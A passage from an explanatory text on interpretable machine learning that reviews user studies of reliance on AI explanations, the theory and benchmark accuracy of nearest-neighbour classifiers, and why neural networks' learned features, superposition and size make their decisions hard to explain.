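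Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured this over-reliance more directly. Their 274 participants first named a bird themselves, then saw a network's suggestion and could change their answer. The network named 7 of the 12 birds correctly. When participants had been right and the network was wrong, they kept their answer 89% of the time on average if they saw no explanation, 79% if they saw two similar photos, and 73% if they saw both similar photos and heatmaps.

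The photos also seemed to make people more willing to accept good advice. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the network's correct one 49% of the time, compared with 41% without an explanation. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy was 65% with similar photos and 67% with no explanation.

In a second task, Casolin and colleagues asked participants to guess the network's answer from the explanation alone. When the network was wrong and both similar photos matched its answer, people who saw the photos guessed that answer far more often than people who saw heatmaps. Yet people who saw similar photos had been more easily misled in the first task. An explanation can therefore make a classifier more predictable without making its errors easier to notice.

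Other trials have had conflicting results. According to Casolin and colleagues, examples helped people identify wrong advice in one study of image classification, but a clinical study found no significant difference between examples and feature scores in how often people accepted recommendations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests one reason for such differences.

This 2025 paper reanalyses two earlier trials. In the first, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and examples gave them information they lacked and improved their decisions. In the second, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations added little to what people could already see, and their decisions barely improved.

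The most encouraging results come from a small trial whose examples closely resemble k-NN explanations. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to guess either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession an online biography described. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the predictions. The researchers found the two nearest training examples by Euclidean distance and showed participants the true answer and the model's prediction for each.

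With these neighbours, people were right about 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with about 60% on their own. The model was right in about 62.5% of the trial cases. Copying the neighbours' true answers would have made people right only 60% to 63% of the time, so they must have reasoned about the examples. Feature scores made people less accurate when the model was wrong, but neighbours did not.

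The model's mistakes on the neighbours seem to have been important in warning people that it might be wrong about the case too. When the model was wrong about the case and both its neighbours, people gave the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions. When it was wrong about the case but right about both neighbours, they did so in only 9 of 33. Chen and colleagues also observed people comparing the cases in detail and noticing features they had overlooked. However, most participants had experience with machine learning, and they had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than a busy loan officer would be.

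A bank that uses k-NN could give its staff the same warning by running a leave-one-out check on each neighbour. In the example, with k = 3 and both features in thousands, the classifier gets A, B and C wrong. An officer who saw this result would have good reason not to rely on the prediction, even though the three records and the 2 to 1 vote look like reasonable grounds for a loan.

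## Why are nearest-neighbour classifiers less accurate?

No classifier can get every loan right, because two applicants with identical features may have different outcomes. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given features. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with two classes and unlimited data, a k-NN classifier with k = 1, which copies the nearest neighbour's class, has an error rate of at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error. If the Bayes error is 5%, this classifier is wrong in at most 9.5% of cases.

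That is a strong guarantee for such a simple method. But it depends on neighbours that are almost identical to the new case, and real databases often don't contain any.

### What k-NN could do with unlimited data

Suppose 90% of applicants with a certain income and debt repay their loans. The best classifier predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited records, a new applicant's nearest neighbour has practically the same income and debt, so the neighbour also had a 90% chance of repaying. The nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the neighbour's outcome for her, so it is wrong whenever the two outcomes differ. Either she defaults and the neighbour repaid (10% × 90%), or she repays and the neighbour defaulted (90% × 10%), so its total error rate is 18%.

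More generally, if the less likely outcome has probability q, the error rate for such cases is 2q(1 − q), as Carnegie Mellon University's notes show. The value of q differs between kinds of applicant, and its average is R, the Bayes error. The average of 2q(1 − q) is therefore 2R minus twice the average of q². Since the average of q² can't be smaller than R², the overall error rate is at most 2R − 2R², which is Cover and Hart's bound. The error rate reaches this bound if q is the same for everyone. It equals R if every case is either certain or a coin toss, because any prediction about a coin toss is wrong half the time.

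A larger k reduces the influence of one unusual neighbour. The table gives the error rates with unlimited data for two kinds of applicant.

| k | Less likely outcome has a 10% chance | Less likely outcome has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 46.3% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 43.1% |
| Best possible classifier | 10.0% | 40.0% |

Five neighbours are nearly enough for the clear cases, but even 25 leave a noticeable gap for the close ones. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that k-NN can close the gap, whatever the distribution of the data. The number of neighbours has to grow without limit as the database grows, but shrink as a share of it. Setting k to the square root of the number of records meets both conditions. A bank with 10,000 records would use 100 neighbours (1%), and a bank with a million would use 1,000 (0.1%).

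Statisticians call a method with this property consistent. Consistency only describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and Stone's theorem does not give the amount needed. Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that no single amount is enough for every problem. For any classifier and any number of training examples, there is a problem that a perfect classifier would solve without error but on which the trained classifier still does little better than guessing.

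### Why the nearest cases may not be near

Suppose a bank rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, and its records are spread evenly over the possible values. It classifies an applicant using the 1% of records most like hers. With two features, income and debt, a square that encloses 1% of the records has sides of 0.1, so the applicant's neighbours come from a tenth of the range of each feature. With d features, the square becomes a d-dimensional cube with edges of length 0.01 to the power 1/d.

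| Number of features | Edge of a cube holding 1% of the records | Edge of a cube holding one record in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.87 |

With ten features, the cube covers 63% of the range of each one. If incomes run from 0 to 100,000 euros, the borrowers counted as similar to an applicant may differ from one another in income by up to 63,000 euros. With 100 features, the cube covers almost the whole range of each feature. A larger database helps little. With a million records and ten features, the bank still has to search a quarter of the range of each feature to find a single neighbour.

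This is one form of the curse of dimensionality. Carnegie Mellon University's notes derive how quickly the nearest neighbour gets closer to the new case as the number of records, n, increases. The chance that a given record lies within a small distance r of the new case is roughly proportional to r to the power d, where d is the number of features. The nearest neighbour is farther away than r only if all n records are. For that chance to stay the same as n grows, r must shrink in proportion to n to the power −1/d. Halving the typical distance therefore takes 4 times as many records with two features, and 1,024 times as many with ten.

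### Noise, blur and the speed of learning

A larger k averages out more luck but brings in less similar neighbours. k-NN in effect estimates the new applicant's chance of repaying as the share of her neighbours who repaid. If the true chance is 50%, this share will typically be off by about 10 percentage points with 25 neighbours and about 5 with 100. This error is noise, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Less similar neighbours can also make the estimate less accurate, because their chance of repaying may differ from hers.

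Blur depends on how sharply the chance of repaying changes from one kind of applicant to the next. A common assumption is that this chance changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. The blur is then at most proportional to the distance to the kth neighbour, which is roughly (k/n) to the power 1/d. Noise and blur balance when k is proportional to n to the power 2/(d + 2). The error rate then exceeds the Bayes error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to n to the power −1/(d + 2).

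| Number of features | Balanced k for a million records | Increase in records needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 16 times |
| 10 | 10 | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 1 | about 5 × 10³⁰ times |

These figures ignore constant factors, which differ from problem to problem, but the trend is clear. With more features, a bank has to average over fewer neighbours to keep them reasonably close, so chance affects the result more. With 100 features, it couldn't collect enough data to make a noticeable difference.

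Yuhong Yang showed in 1999 that no classifier can guarantee a faster rate than k-NN if smoothness is all that one can assume about the data. Other classifiers do better because they are built to exploit the additional structure that real data usually have. For example, each feature might raise or lower the predicted value by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. Stone proved in 1985 that an additive model, which assumes this pattern, can then learn as fast as if there were only one feature. It would need only about 8 times as many records to halve its error, whether there were 10 features or 100. k-NN doesn't use this pattern, because it classifies each case using only the few records nearest to it.

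### Distances that are all alike

In 1999, Kevin Beyer and colleagues described a related difficulty. They proved that, under broad conditions, a new case's distances to its nearest and farthest stored cases become almost equal as the number of features grows. This happens because a squared distance is a sum with one term for each feature. If the features vary more or less independently, large and small terms tend to offset each other, so every sum ends up close to the average.

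When data are evenly spread, the distances between random pairs of cases typically vary by about 6% of their average with 100 features and about 0.6% with 10,000. A small measurement error can then change which cases count as nearest. Beyer and colleagues found that the effect could be serious with as few as 10 to 15 features.

The theorem does not apply when the stored cases form tight, well-separated clusters and the new case belongs to one of them. Members of its own cluster are then much closer to it than all the other cases, even when the data has many features. For example, doctors who compare patients on 300 test results could still get meaningful neighbours if a disease shifts many of the results at once.

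Features unrelated to the outcome are more damaging. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which measures income and debt in thousands of euros, adds the last two digits of each customer's account number as a third feature. The applicant's digits are 50.

| Borrower | Outcome | Last two digits | Distance without the digits | Distance with the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaid | 85 | 2.2 | 35.1 |
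| B | Repaid | 20 | 2.8 | 30.1 |
| C | Defaulted | 52 | 9 | 9.2 |
| D | Defaulted | 47 | 10 | 10.4 |
| E | Repaid | 60 | 20.6 | 22.9 |

With k = 3, the neighbours are now C, D and E, and the prediction changes from repayment to default. A linear model trained on enough records would give the digits a weight close to zero, and a decision tree would rarely split on them. Plain k-NN has no training stage in which it could learn to give them less weight. Standardising the features wouldn't solve the problem, because the digits would then count as much as income. Someone has to remove such features, or a separate procedure has to learn a better distance from the data.

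A hospital with hundreds of measurements per patient may not know which ones matter for a given disease. Each irrelevant measurement adds a random amount to the distance between any two patients. If there are enough irrelevant measurements, they affect the distance more than the few that matter.

### Data that vary in only a few directions

Defenders of k-NN can reply that evenly spread data are a worst case. Real features are often correlated. People with high incomes tend to pay more tax, have larger savings and live in more expensive homes, so four columns in a bank's file may contain little more information than one. Photographs of a face have thousands of pixels, but if only the angle of the head and the lighting change, a few numbers can describe how the photographs differ.

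The accuracy of k-NN then depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the number of nearby cases grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a case encloses about four times as many records, the data are two-dimensional at that point, even if each record has 100 features. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that how quickly k-NN's error falls as records are added depends on the intrinsic dimension near the new case, not on the number of features. The theorem is about predicting a number, such as the chance of repayment, but its guarantee also applies to a classifier that picks the more likely class. If a bank's 100 features vary in only four directions, it needs 64 times as many records to halve the excess error, instead of 5 × 10³⁰ times as many.

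This explains why k-NN works at all on data with hundreds of features, but the intrinsic dimension may still be too high for it to be accurate. Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it is up to about 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and up to about 26 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both figures are far below the number of pixels, but at these upper estimates, by the formula above, halving the excess error would still take about 33,000 times as many digits or 270 million times as many photographs. Irrelevant features also remain a problem because they raise the intrinsic dimension if they vary independently of the others.

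### How large the gap is on images

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 784 pixels each. According to the list of results that Yann LeCun published with the dataset, k-NN with the Euclidean distance between raw pixels gets about 3.1% of the test images wrong. LeNet-5, a neural network from 1998, gets 0.95% wrong, and a committee of 35 later networks gets 0.23% wrong. k-NN's accuracy of about 97% would still be good enough for many purposes.

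CIFAR-10 is much harder for k-NN. It has 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and each image is 3,072 numbers. The notes for Stanford's CS231n course report that a classifier with k = 1 labels 38.6% of test images correctly with the Manhattan distance and 35.4% with the Euclidean distance. Random guessing would get 10% right, and neural networks trained on the same images get more than 95% right.

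These results show that 50,000 images are far too few for a single neighbour to come near the accuracy it would have with unlimited data. Networks misclassify less than 5% of the images, so the Bayes error must also be below 5%. By Cover and Hart's theorem, which extends to more than two classes, a single neighbour would then be wrong less than 10% of the time if there were enough images. With 50,000 images, it is wrong more than 60% of the time.

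Pixel distances fail because they don't measure what people mean by similarity. If a black-and-white image shows a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, 20 where it was and 20 where it is now. Erasing the line changes only 20, so an empty image counts as closer to the original than the shifted line does. In photographs, large areas of background also dominate the distance. The CS231n notes point out that images with similar overall colours end up close together, so a dog on a white background may have a frog on a white background as a neighbour.

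MNIST is easier partly because its creators centred the digits and scaled them to the same size, which removed much of this irrelevant variation. A better distance can remove more of it. LeCun's list includes versions of k-NN that let one digit bend and shift slightly before comparing it with another, and they misclassify only about 0.5% of the images. They vote as ordinary k-NN does, so the improvement comes entirely from the distance. Nobody has designed a comparably good distance for photographs by hand. On photographs, k-NN becomes much more accurate if it compares the learned representations inside a neural network, but those representations are hard to explain.

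### How large the gap is on tables

A bank's records are tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. The most thorough comparison of methods for such data is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard that launched with 51 datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues chose these from 1,053, rejecting the rest for reasons such as being duplicates, artificial or too small. The task is to predict a class in 38 of the datasets and a number in the other 13.

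The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A method gains points by having a lower error than another method on the same dataset, and a method with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven. An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000 by definition. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the leaderboard on 31 October with 99 entries. Many methods appear several times, once with default settings and again after tuning. The best version of a method usually combines several models of the same type with different settings.

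| Method | Rating with default settings | Rating when tuned and combined | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | – | 4% |
| RealMLP (network trained on each dataset) | 1,220 | 1,476 | 15% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,192 | 1,254 | 21% |
| k-NN | 631 | 993 | 29% |
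| Linear model | 861 | 988 | 34% |

The last column compares the tuned version, where there is one, with whichever method did best on each dataset. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A generalised additive model is a transparent model that adds up one curve per feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalised additive model that uses boosting to build the curves.

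Tuned k-NN is about as accurate as linear models, as the five-point difference in their ratings is much smaller than the margins of error. It is clearly less accurate than everything else in the table. Based on the ratings, it would have a higher error than the EBM on about 82% of datasets, LightGBM on 92% and RealMLP on 94%. With default settings, k-NN ranks last of all 99 entries.

Being easy to explain is not the reason k-NN is less accurate. The EBM is also transparent, yet its score is closer to RealMLP's (221 points higher) than to k-NN's (261 points lower). Much of its advantage over k-NN probably comes from the additive structure described earlier, which lets an EBM learn the effect of each feature from all the records at once.

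Developers train the newer, pretrained networks once, on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. For a new dataset, the network takes the labelled examples as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reported that every method in TabArena's top ten was either a network of this kind or an automated system that optimises and combines many models. Prior Labs sells such networks, but pretrained networks also hold all ten top places in the version of the leaderboard in Cheng and colleagues' report.

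These networks may have something in common with k-NN. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Biloš and others, which found that the networks produce their answers through simple comparisons of similarity. Another entry, ModernNCA, lets nearby training examples vote but uses a neural network to learn the distance. It reaches about 1,368 points, slightly more than XGBoost, a popular type of boosted trees. As with the handwritten digits, k-NN seems to be less accurate because of how it measures distance, not because it relies on a vote.

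k-NN's performance also depends heavily on its setup. Tuning and combining raises its rating by 362 points, more than for any other method in the table. Its rating has risen since the leaderboard opened in 2025, when even the tuned version had only 684 points. Ratings depend partly on which other methods take part, but k-NN's errors must also have fallen, probably because the benchmark now uses a better version of it. In 2025, the best method's error was on average 45% lower than k-NN's, and it is now 29% lower, even though the best methods have improved.

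Combining several k-NN classifiers accounts for 105 of the 362 points, but it makes decisions harder to explain. A loan officer would have to check several lists of neighbours, each with its own settings and share of the final vote.

TabArena also tests methods only on randomly chosen cases from the same source as the training examples. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 142 datasets, some of which require predictions for a later period or for groups missing from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital. Boosted trees and networks trained on each dataset did better than pretrained networks on new groups and on very large datasets. Prior Labs reports that its latest model has since narrowed the gap. The benchmark does not include k-NN, which would probably do badly whenever patients at a new hospital differ systematically from all the stored ones, because even their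 nearest neighbours would be poor guides.

### Evidence that the gap is often small

Billa and colleagues found much smaller differences between methods when they compared seven transparent classifiers on 79 two-class datasets. Besides k-NN, they tested logistic regression (a linear model), two kinds of decision tree, two kinds of additive model (including EBMs) and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly. The other five, including k-NN, performed too similarly to be ranked reliably.

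They also tried to predict which classifier would perform best on a given dataset from properties such as its size, the number of features and the overlap between classes, but this rarely worked. When the task was to predict a number instead of a class, the ranking was clear, with EBMs first and k-NN in the lowest of three groups. The accuracy of k-NN fell sharply as the number of features rose, as the theory suggests.

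The comparison can't show how far k-NN is behind the most accurate methods, because it includes neither boosted trees nor an ordinary neural network. It does seem to conflict with TabArena, which shows a large gap between k-NN and EBMs. The choice of datasets may partly explain this. Billa and colleagues took theirs from a repository of 450 datasets. Erickson and colleagues considered all 450 and hundreds of others for TabArena, but kept only 51. They left out datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, where luck can easily hide a real difference between two methods.

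The scoring also differs. Billa and colleagues mainly judged yes-or-no predictions, while TabArena measures how well a method ranks positive cases above negative ones in two-class problems. With k = 5 and equal votes, k-NN can give only six scores, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, so it ranks many cases as tied. But this is at most a partial explanation, because Billa and colleagues found no clear ranking of the methods when they scored predicted probabilities either.

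Elo ratings can also make small differences look large, since a method that is slightly better on every dataset wins every comparison. The differences in the last column of the table are more moderate. The best method's error is on average 21% lower than the EBM's and 29% lower than k-NN's. This is a real disadvantage for both, but a bank might not notice it on a single dataset.

Researchers also disagree about how well k-NN handles small datasets with many features. According to Billa and colleagues, Scholz and Wimmer found that it did well on artificial data of this kind. Billa and colleagues found that it was weak on real datasets of this kind, especially when the proportions of the two classes differed between the training and test data. They attribute this to gaps between the training examples, which are too few to cover the possible combinations of features. Their result is probably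 the better guide for a hospital or bank, because artificial data may lack the noise and irregularity of real records.

### When k-NN is accurate enough

k-NN has the best chance when there are only a few features, all of them relevant and on sensible scales, and when the database is large enough to contain close matches for most new cases. It can also do well when the classes form irregular clusters that no straight line could separate. A linear model would miss such a pattern, and an EBM might too if the pattern depends on several features at once.

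k-NN's uneven results on TabArena suggest that such datasets exist. Tuned k-NN and an untuned random forest have almost the same average rank, about 80th of 99. But when the average gives more weight to high places, k-NN does better, at 56 compared with 73 for the random forest. k-NN must therefore have done much better on some datasets than its overall rating suggests, and worse on others.

Nobody can reliably predict which datasets these are, so a bank has to test k-NN on its own records. It could choose k and the features by cross-validation, then compare k-NN with an EBM and boosted trees on loans kept out of training. A small difference may be due to chance, because with 1,000 test loans and an error rate of about 10%, the measured rate is uncertain by roughly two percentage points either way.

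If the difference is real, the bank has to decide whether to accept it. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, a difference of one percentage point means 100 more wrong decisions. That may be acceptable if loan officers review the neighbours and catch some of the mistakes, but the user studies described earlier suggest that they will not catch them all. A gap as large as the one on CIFAR-10 would be too large for any review to make up for.

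## Why can a neural network's reasons not be read from its weights?

Neural networks classify photographs far more accurately than k-NN on raw pixels, mainly because they first turn the pixels into new features, learned in training to suit the task. But nobody chooses or names these features, so decisions based on them are hard to explain.

### The forward pass

A forward pass is the calculation that takes a trained network from an input to an answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write the calculation in layer i as:

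hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ)

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, or the input features for the first layer. Wᵢ is a table of weights, and bᵢ is a list of constants called biases. The function f is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score, and the output is yes if the score reaches a threshold.

A single unit is much like the linear model from the loan example. Suppose its weights are 1 for income and −2 for debt, and its bias is −12. For the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10, it calculates 40 − 20 − 12 = 8 and outputs 8. If her debts were 20, the sum would be −12 and the unit would output 0.

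That cut-off at zero lets a unit respond to some cases and ignore others, and later layers can combine these responses. Without it, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose the bank wants to flag an application for a fraud check if the applicant's address and phone number are from different countries. The input x₁ is 1 if the address is abroad and 0 if it isn't, and x₂ records the same for the phone number. To keep things simple, there is only one foreign country. A network with two inner units can do the job:

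h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

answer = 1 (flag the application) if the score is above 0.5, otherwise 0

| Address abroad (x₁) | Phone abroad (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An applicant might ask how much her foreign address counted in the decision. The address raises her score by 1 if her phone number is domestic, but lowers it by 1 if her phone number is also foreign. Its effect therefore depends on the phone number, even though every weight in the network is fixed.

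No linear model could make these decisions, because it would have to add one fixed amount to the score for a foreign address and another for a foreign phone number. If either amount alone pushed the score over the threshold, both together would push it even higher. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), includes this pattern among the hard cases for linear classifiers.

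The inner units succeed by giving each application two new features. The first, h₁, counts the foreign details, and the second, h₂, detects whether both are foreign. A nearest-neighbour test, which assigns each of the four possible applications the class of the nearest other one, shows the effect. With the original inputs, all four predictions are wrong, because the closest applications always differ in one detail and so belong to the other class. With h₁ and h₂, the two mismatched applications become identical and two predictions are right. With the final score, all four are right.

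This network is still easy to explain. Its rule is "flag the application if exactly one detail is foreign", and a decision tree with two questions could apply the same rule. An interaction between two features therefore doesn't make a classifier opaque by itself. A network becomes hard to explain when it has thousands of inputs and has built inner features whose meaning nobody knows.

### How good the learned features are

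DINOv3, a vision model that Meta released in 2025, shows how much accuracy comes from learned features. It is self-supervised, meaning that it learned from photos without class labels. Meta trained it to produce similar representations for different crops of the same photo and to fill in missing parts of the representation.

A network trained this way learns to give similar representations to different crops of one photo, so it is much less sensitive to small shifts than the pixel distances described earlier.

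Researchers test the representations by freezing the network, so that its weights no longer change, and running k-NN on its output. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the procedure for ImageNet. The network converts all 1,281,167 labelled training photos into lists of numbers, and k-NN compares each new photo's list with them. Closer neighbours count more. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, a neighbour at 0.9 counts about four times as much as one at 0.8.

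In *DINOv3* (2025), k-NN on a network's frozen features labelled 84.6% of the ImageNet test photos correctly, and a linear classifier on the same features reached 87.2%. The network had completed only a fifth of the usual training steps. Direct comparisons between features and pixels are available for other image collections.

| Images | k-NN on raw pixels | k-NN on learned features |
|---|---|---|
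| CIFAR-10 photos | 35–39% | 98.1% |
| Handwritten shorthand signs | 90.1% | 98.5–99.0% |
| Shorthand signs in a medieval manuscript | 4.2% | 25.2–38.8% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for learned features comes from *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), which used a compressed version of the features from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. The other two rows come from *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026), a study of an ancient Roman shorthand. That study used the same similarity measure for pixels and for the features of four networks, so the difference must come from the features. The manuscript results also show that learned features can be far better than pixels but still not good enough.

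The comparison on photos is less even, because DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images and k-NN on pixels cannot use unlabelled photos. Those images were selected from 17 billion Instagram photos and from public collections that included ImageNet itself. Depending on how the researchers selected the training photos, the accuracy of k-NN on the network's features ranged from 79.4% to 84.6% on ImageNet.

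Features from a network trained with labels also work well. In *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021), such a network labelled 76.0% of ImageNet photos correctly, and k-NN on its features labelled 72.7% correctly. Most of the network's accuracy therefore came from its features, since replacing its last step with a vote lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

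The last step is often the easiest part of a network to understand, because it is usually a linear model. In the loan example, the applicant could learn from such a model that her debts took 20 points off her score. In DINOv3, we could learn only that, for example, the 2,317th of 4,096 numbers had added 0.4. That would be exact, but nobody would know what the 2,317th number measures.

Shortening a representation to make it easier to understand can make it much less accurate. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders* also tested k-NN on ImageNet with compressed features. The classifier was right 77.2% of the time with 768 numbers per image, 65.1% with 128, and 46.4% with 64. Even 64 unnamed numbers are too many for a person to make sense of. Another compression method might keep more accuracy, since this one was designed for generating images.

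### Interactions between many features

The effect of the address depends on one other feature in the two-input network, but in a larger network a feature's effect can depend on all the others.

A network with ReLU units behaves like a linear model with fixed weights as long as the same units stay above zero. When a change in the input switches a unit on or off, the weights of that linear model change. If the two inputs could take any value from 0 to 1, the network's score would be x₁ + x₂ while their sum was below 1 and 2 − x₁ − x₂ when it was above 1, so the weight of each input would switch from 1 to −1.

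A network with three inputs and a single layer of 100 units can have up to 166,751 regions with different weights. With 784 pixels as inputs, the maximum is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Trained networks may have far fewer, but nobody could explain the whole network by listing the weights for each region. The weights for one region describe one case exactly, but a slightly different case may fall into another region.

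Interactions between pixels matter for accuracy on photos. A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight and gets only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with more than 95% for neural networks. But not every pixel has to interact with every other one. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that examines patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the evidence. For 87.6% of ImageNet photos, the correct class was among its five best guesses. We can see how much each patch contributed, but more than a thousand pixels still interact within each patch.

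### Concepts spread over many units

Training rewards correct answers, and a neural network can often reach them just as well by spreading a concept, such as "striped" or "furry", over several inner units as by giving it a single unit. If each unit stood for one concept, an explanation could list the most active units.

Suppose one unit outputs the amount of stripes plus the amount of fur, and another outputs the amount of stripes minus the amount of fur. Neither unit measures stripes alone, so someone who examined the units one at a time would not find the amount of stripes. But the next layer can still use that amount, because adding the two outputs and halving the result gives it.

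Trained networks do spread concepts in this way. In 2018, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi tried to detect concepts in image networks from single units and from weighted combinations of units, and found that most concepts needed a combination. The same year, Ari Morcos and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when they switched off units in image networks. Units that responded mainly to one class were no more important to accuracy than units with no obvious meaning.

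Bolei Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing a single unit hardly affected a network's overall accuracy but could greatly reduce its accuracy on a few classes. An explanation based on one unit may therefore be right for some decisions. To find out which ones, researchers have to test the unit's effect on the network's answer, because its most noticeable response may have little to do with that answer.

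### Units that serve several unrelated concepts

A unit can also respond to unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When this unit is active, we can't explain its activity simply by saying that the network detected a cat.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has units. A feature here is something the network represents internally, such as the presence of a violin, rather than one of its inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that under superposition, the features can't each have their own unit.

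Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list. When each feature was usually absent, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by arranging the features in regular shapes, including triangles and pentagons.

A pentagon allows two units to store five features. The names in this example are invented.

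| Feature present | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Violin | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tractor | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Lighthouse | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Spaniel | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Teapot | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The next layer can detect a violin by subtracting 0.31 from unit A and applying ReLU. A violin gives 0.69, and each of the other four gives 0. But if a tractor and a teapot appear together, unit A has a value of 0.62 and the result is 0.31, as if there were a faint violin. This is called interference. If the features rarely occur together, the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses through these errors.

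Someone who looked only at unit A would see it react to all five objects. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how this overlap grows as a network packs more features into the same space. The features barely affect each other at low compression but interfere substantially at high compression.

Superposition also makes features harder to read. In the simplest case, two rare features share one number, which is positive for the first and negative for the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that a reading method with ReLU can recover almost all the variation in both features, while a purely linear method can recover at most half. So a weighted sum of a layer's outputs may miss information that the network can use.

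The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct. *Toy Models of Superposition* warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to them. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. This fits the theory, but Shi and colleagues point out that the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them and can only check the estimates indirectly. On several of these checks, methods whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

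A unit with mixed responses doesn't prove superposition either. The two units that mix stripes and fur each respond to both concepts, but together they store only two features in two dimensions, so the features don't interfere. Some features also have a more complicated shape than a single direction, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. So although it is well established that units can have several meanings, it is much less certain how often superposition is the reason.

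### Sheer size

The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion weights in 40 blocks of layers. Reading them all at one per second would take more than 200 years. The model divides a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, and a forward pass on that photo takes more than a trillion multiplications.

A k-NN classifier with a million stored loans is also too large for anyone to work through by hand, but only the five nearest borrowers vote on a given decision, so a loan officer can concentrate on those five files. A neural network has no step that narrows things down this far. Some units output zero for a given photo, but vast numbers of weights still contribute to the answer.

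Many weights are unnecessary, however. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues reduced the number of weights in a well-known image network from 61 million to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, but this doesn't make the network readable. Size would matter less if the remaining weights formed a few parts with clear tasks, as they do in the two-input network, but interactions, spread-out concepts and mixed units make such parts hard to find.

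### How hard it is to find the features that mattered

A bank could ignore the inner units and ask only which inputs mattered. It might look for a sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, or for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. In the two-input network, neither input's value is a sufficient reason by itself, because changing the other input always reverses the answer. For larger networks, it can be extremely difficult to find out whether a set of values is sufficient.

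Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved how difficult these questions are for classifiers with yes-or-no features. Besides networks and linear models, they studied decision diagrams, which test one feature at a time and never test the same feature twice on the way to an answer. As *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains, a decision tree is a diagram of this kind whose branches never rejoin. The table also includes results from Barceló and colleagues' later paper on nearest neighbours, for k-NN with the Hamming distance.

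| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network | k-NN, k = 1 | k-NN, k ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Very hard | Hard | Very hard |
| How many of the possible cases with these values get a yes? | Very hard | Easy | Very hard | – | – |

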